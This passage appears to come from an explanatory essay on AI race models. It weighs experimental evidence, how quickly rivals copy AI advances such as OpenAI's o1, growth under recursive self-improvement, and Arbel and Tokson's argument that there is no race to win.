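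The people in the 2026 study played for about 20 minutes against strangers, for a prize of £2. They had no investors, employees or voters to answer to. A setback cost them only money they had just earned and never harmed their rival, so the study didn't test how people respond to the risk of a shared catastrophe. People who accept a 90% chance of losing £2 might not accept the same chance of dying.

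Small experiments are better at testing whether a mechanism exists than at estimating its strength. If volunteers who know the rules tend to match a rival's risks, modellers have some reason to assume that teams do the same, but the result does not show how strongly a laboratory's board or a government would respond. A more direct test of the race models would give some losers a fixed share of the prize and let one player's setback ruin both players.

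### How long leads last in the AI market

A laboratory or state has less reason to race if rivals can soon copy what it discovers. In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this argument against the idea of a race between the United States and China. They argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader often speeds up its rivals.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Google had a similar experience earlier. In 2017 it published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake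 Google.

Rivals can also learn from a finished product through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models by exchanging more than 16 million messages with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could take even more, since AI companies are easier to break into than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets.

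Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and attribute these leads to factories, large investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can download. AI also depends on chips and data centres, so a lead in those could outlast a lead in algorithms.

In Gan's model, at his baseline decisiveness, a four-month lead like o1's over R1 raises a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 35%. Against two otherwise equally matched rivals, its chance of winning rises from 33% to 40%. At the lower decisiveness that he fits to a less dangerous technology, the same lead would raise it only to 34%. The lag alone isn't enough to tell which figure is right, because that depends on how much of the final prize a four-month lead would secure.

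#### Customers and revenue

Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in the commercial AI market. Such effects make a product more valuable as more people use it, which keeps customers with the first company. Users can switch to whichever model is cheaper, faster or more reliable, and laboratories trade places on performance rankings every month. Arbel and Tokson accept that both sides have strong arguments about whether a company could still build a lasting advantage.

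If several developers can earn money at once and customers switch freely between them, a developer that loses one round still earns a good deal. Today's commercial prize would then look more like a shared prize than a winner-take-all one. But each company has to keep earning its share, which gives it a continuing reason to move fast, as proportional prizes do.

Revenue figures would measure this division only for products on sale now. A developer that expects to control a far more powerful system later may care little about its present share, and military advantage doesn't appear in company accounts.

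Close rankings and frequent changes at the top suggest a mild contest if no lead ever becomes permanent. If one eventually does, they match the conditions in which leaders take the fewest precautions in the public-information version of the 2013 model.

### Whether automated research could make a lead last

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which could lead to the intelligence explosion described earlier. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would give a lasting lead only if growth were exponential. They doubt it would be, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would become bottlenecks.

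The size of a leader's advantage depends on the shape of the growth, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one laboratory begins to improve its AI automatically, and a rival starts doing the same four months later from the same level. Each takes six months to double its capability for the first time. The table shows how many times as capable as its rival the leader is, with time counted from the leader's start.

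| How capability grows | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every month | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| By doubling every six months | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| By doublings that each take 20% less time than the last | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Under linear growth, the rival gradually catches up in relative terms. Under exponential growth, the leader's relative advantage stays constant. A runaway lead requires faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

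The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Leaks would narrow the gap in every row. A leader that kept its best systems for internal research would leak less than one that sold them, because rivals couldn't study or distil a model they had no access to. The evidence of fast imitation in the AI market comes mostly from released models, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly rivals would copy unreleased ones.

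The shape of the growth also affects how much a lead matters. A 1.2-fold advantage might win some customers. Whether a 4.9-fold advantage would let a state disarm its rivals depends on both the speed of research and the military questions that Rendall and colleagues review.

### The objection that there is no race to win

Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI are short and that the competition has no end point. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but states competing over military AI keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. In their view, a state could achieve a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that officials who speak of winning should say so openly if they mean one of these.

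If they are right, models that award one prize to the first team to finish describe the wrong kind of competition. Teams would still have an incentive to neglect safety, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also have no finish line and still race when the danger is low enough. Without a finish line, the important factors are how much profit or security a team loses while it is behind and how easily it can recover.

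A second problem with the objection is that teams act on the prize they expect. Suppose that in the earlier example of two equally able teams, the loser would actually receive half as much as the winner, which is enough for both teams to choose total safety if they know about it. If both wrongly believed that the loser would get nothing, they would choose 50% safety, the same level as under a real winner-take-all prize.

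Arbel and Tokson provide evidence that powerful people hold this belief. The White House's AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. Their argument is therefore most useful as an attempt to change what governments expect, but if only one side accepted it, the other would still have a reason to race.

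The objection is weakest for superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson concede that a nation with such a system might gain enormous strategic advantages, but they argue that building one before anyone knows how to align it would be close to suicide. That may be a good reason for restraint, but it concerns the likelihood of catastrophe rather than the size of the prize, which could still be very large for a team that thinks it can avoid disaster.

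### Which parameters the data inform

The evidence from experiments and the market is mainly about decisiveness and the prize spread. Students competed harder when small differences in performance decided who won, which supports the direction of the effect in the models. DeepSeek quickly followed OpenAI, which suggests that a lead of a few months has not yet been decisive. As for the prize spread, users can easily switch between products, which suggests that losers keep part of the commercial prize, but there is no comparable evidence about a future military prize.

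Enmity is much harder to observe. Anonymous players in a 20-minute game have no reason to hate each other, and paying to win a prize of zero shows a desire to win rather than a dislike of a particular rival's success. In the models, enmity measures how much danger a team would accept to prevent its rival from winning, which a speech meant to persuade voters may not reveal. Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." sounds like an enmity close to 1, but it is only a rough guide.

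Researchers also haven't measured how much safety work slows AI development. Players in the AI race experiment moved 1.5 times as fast when they were unsafe because the researchers set that number in the rules. To estimate the real figure, someone would have to compare the speed of similar AI projects that do different amounts of safety work. Developers have some of the necessary records, but they would need to separate work that only makes a system safer from work that also makes it more useful.
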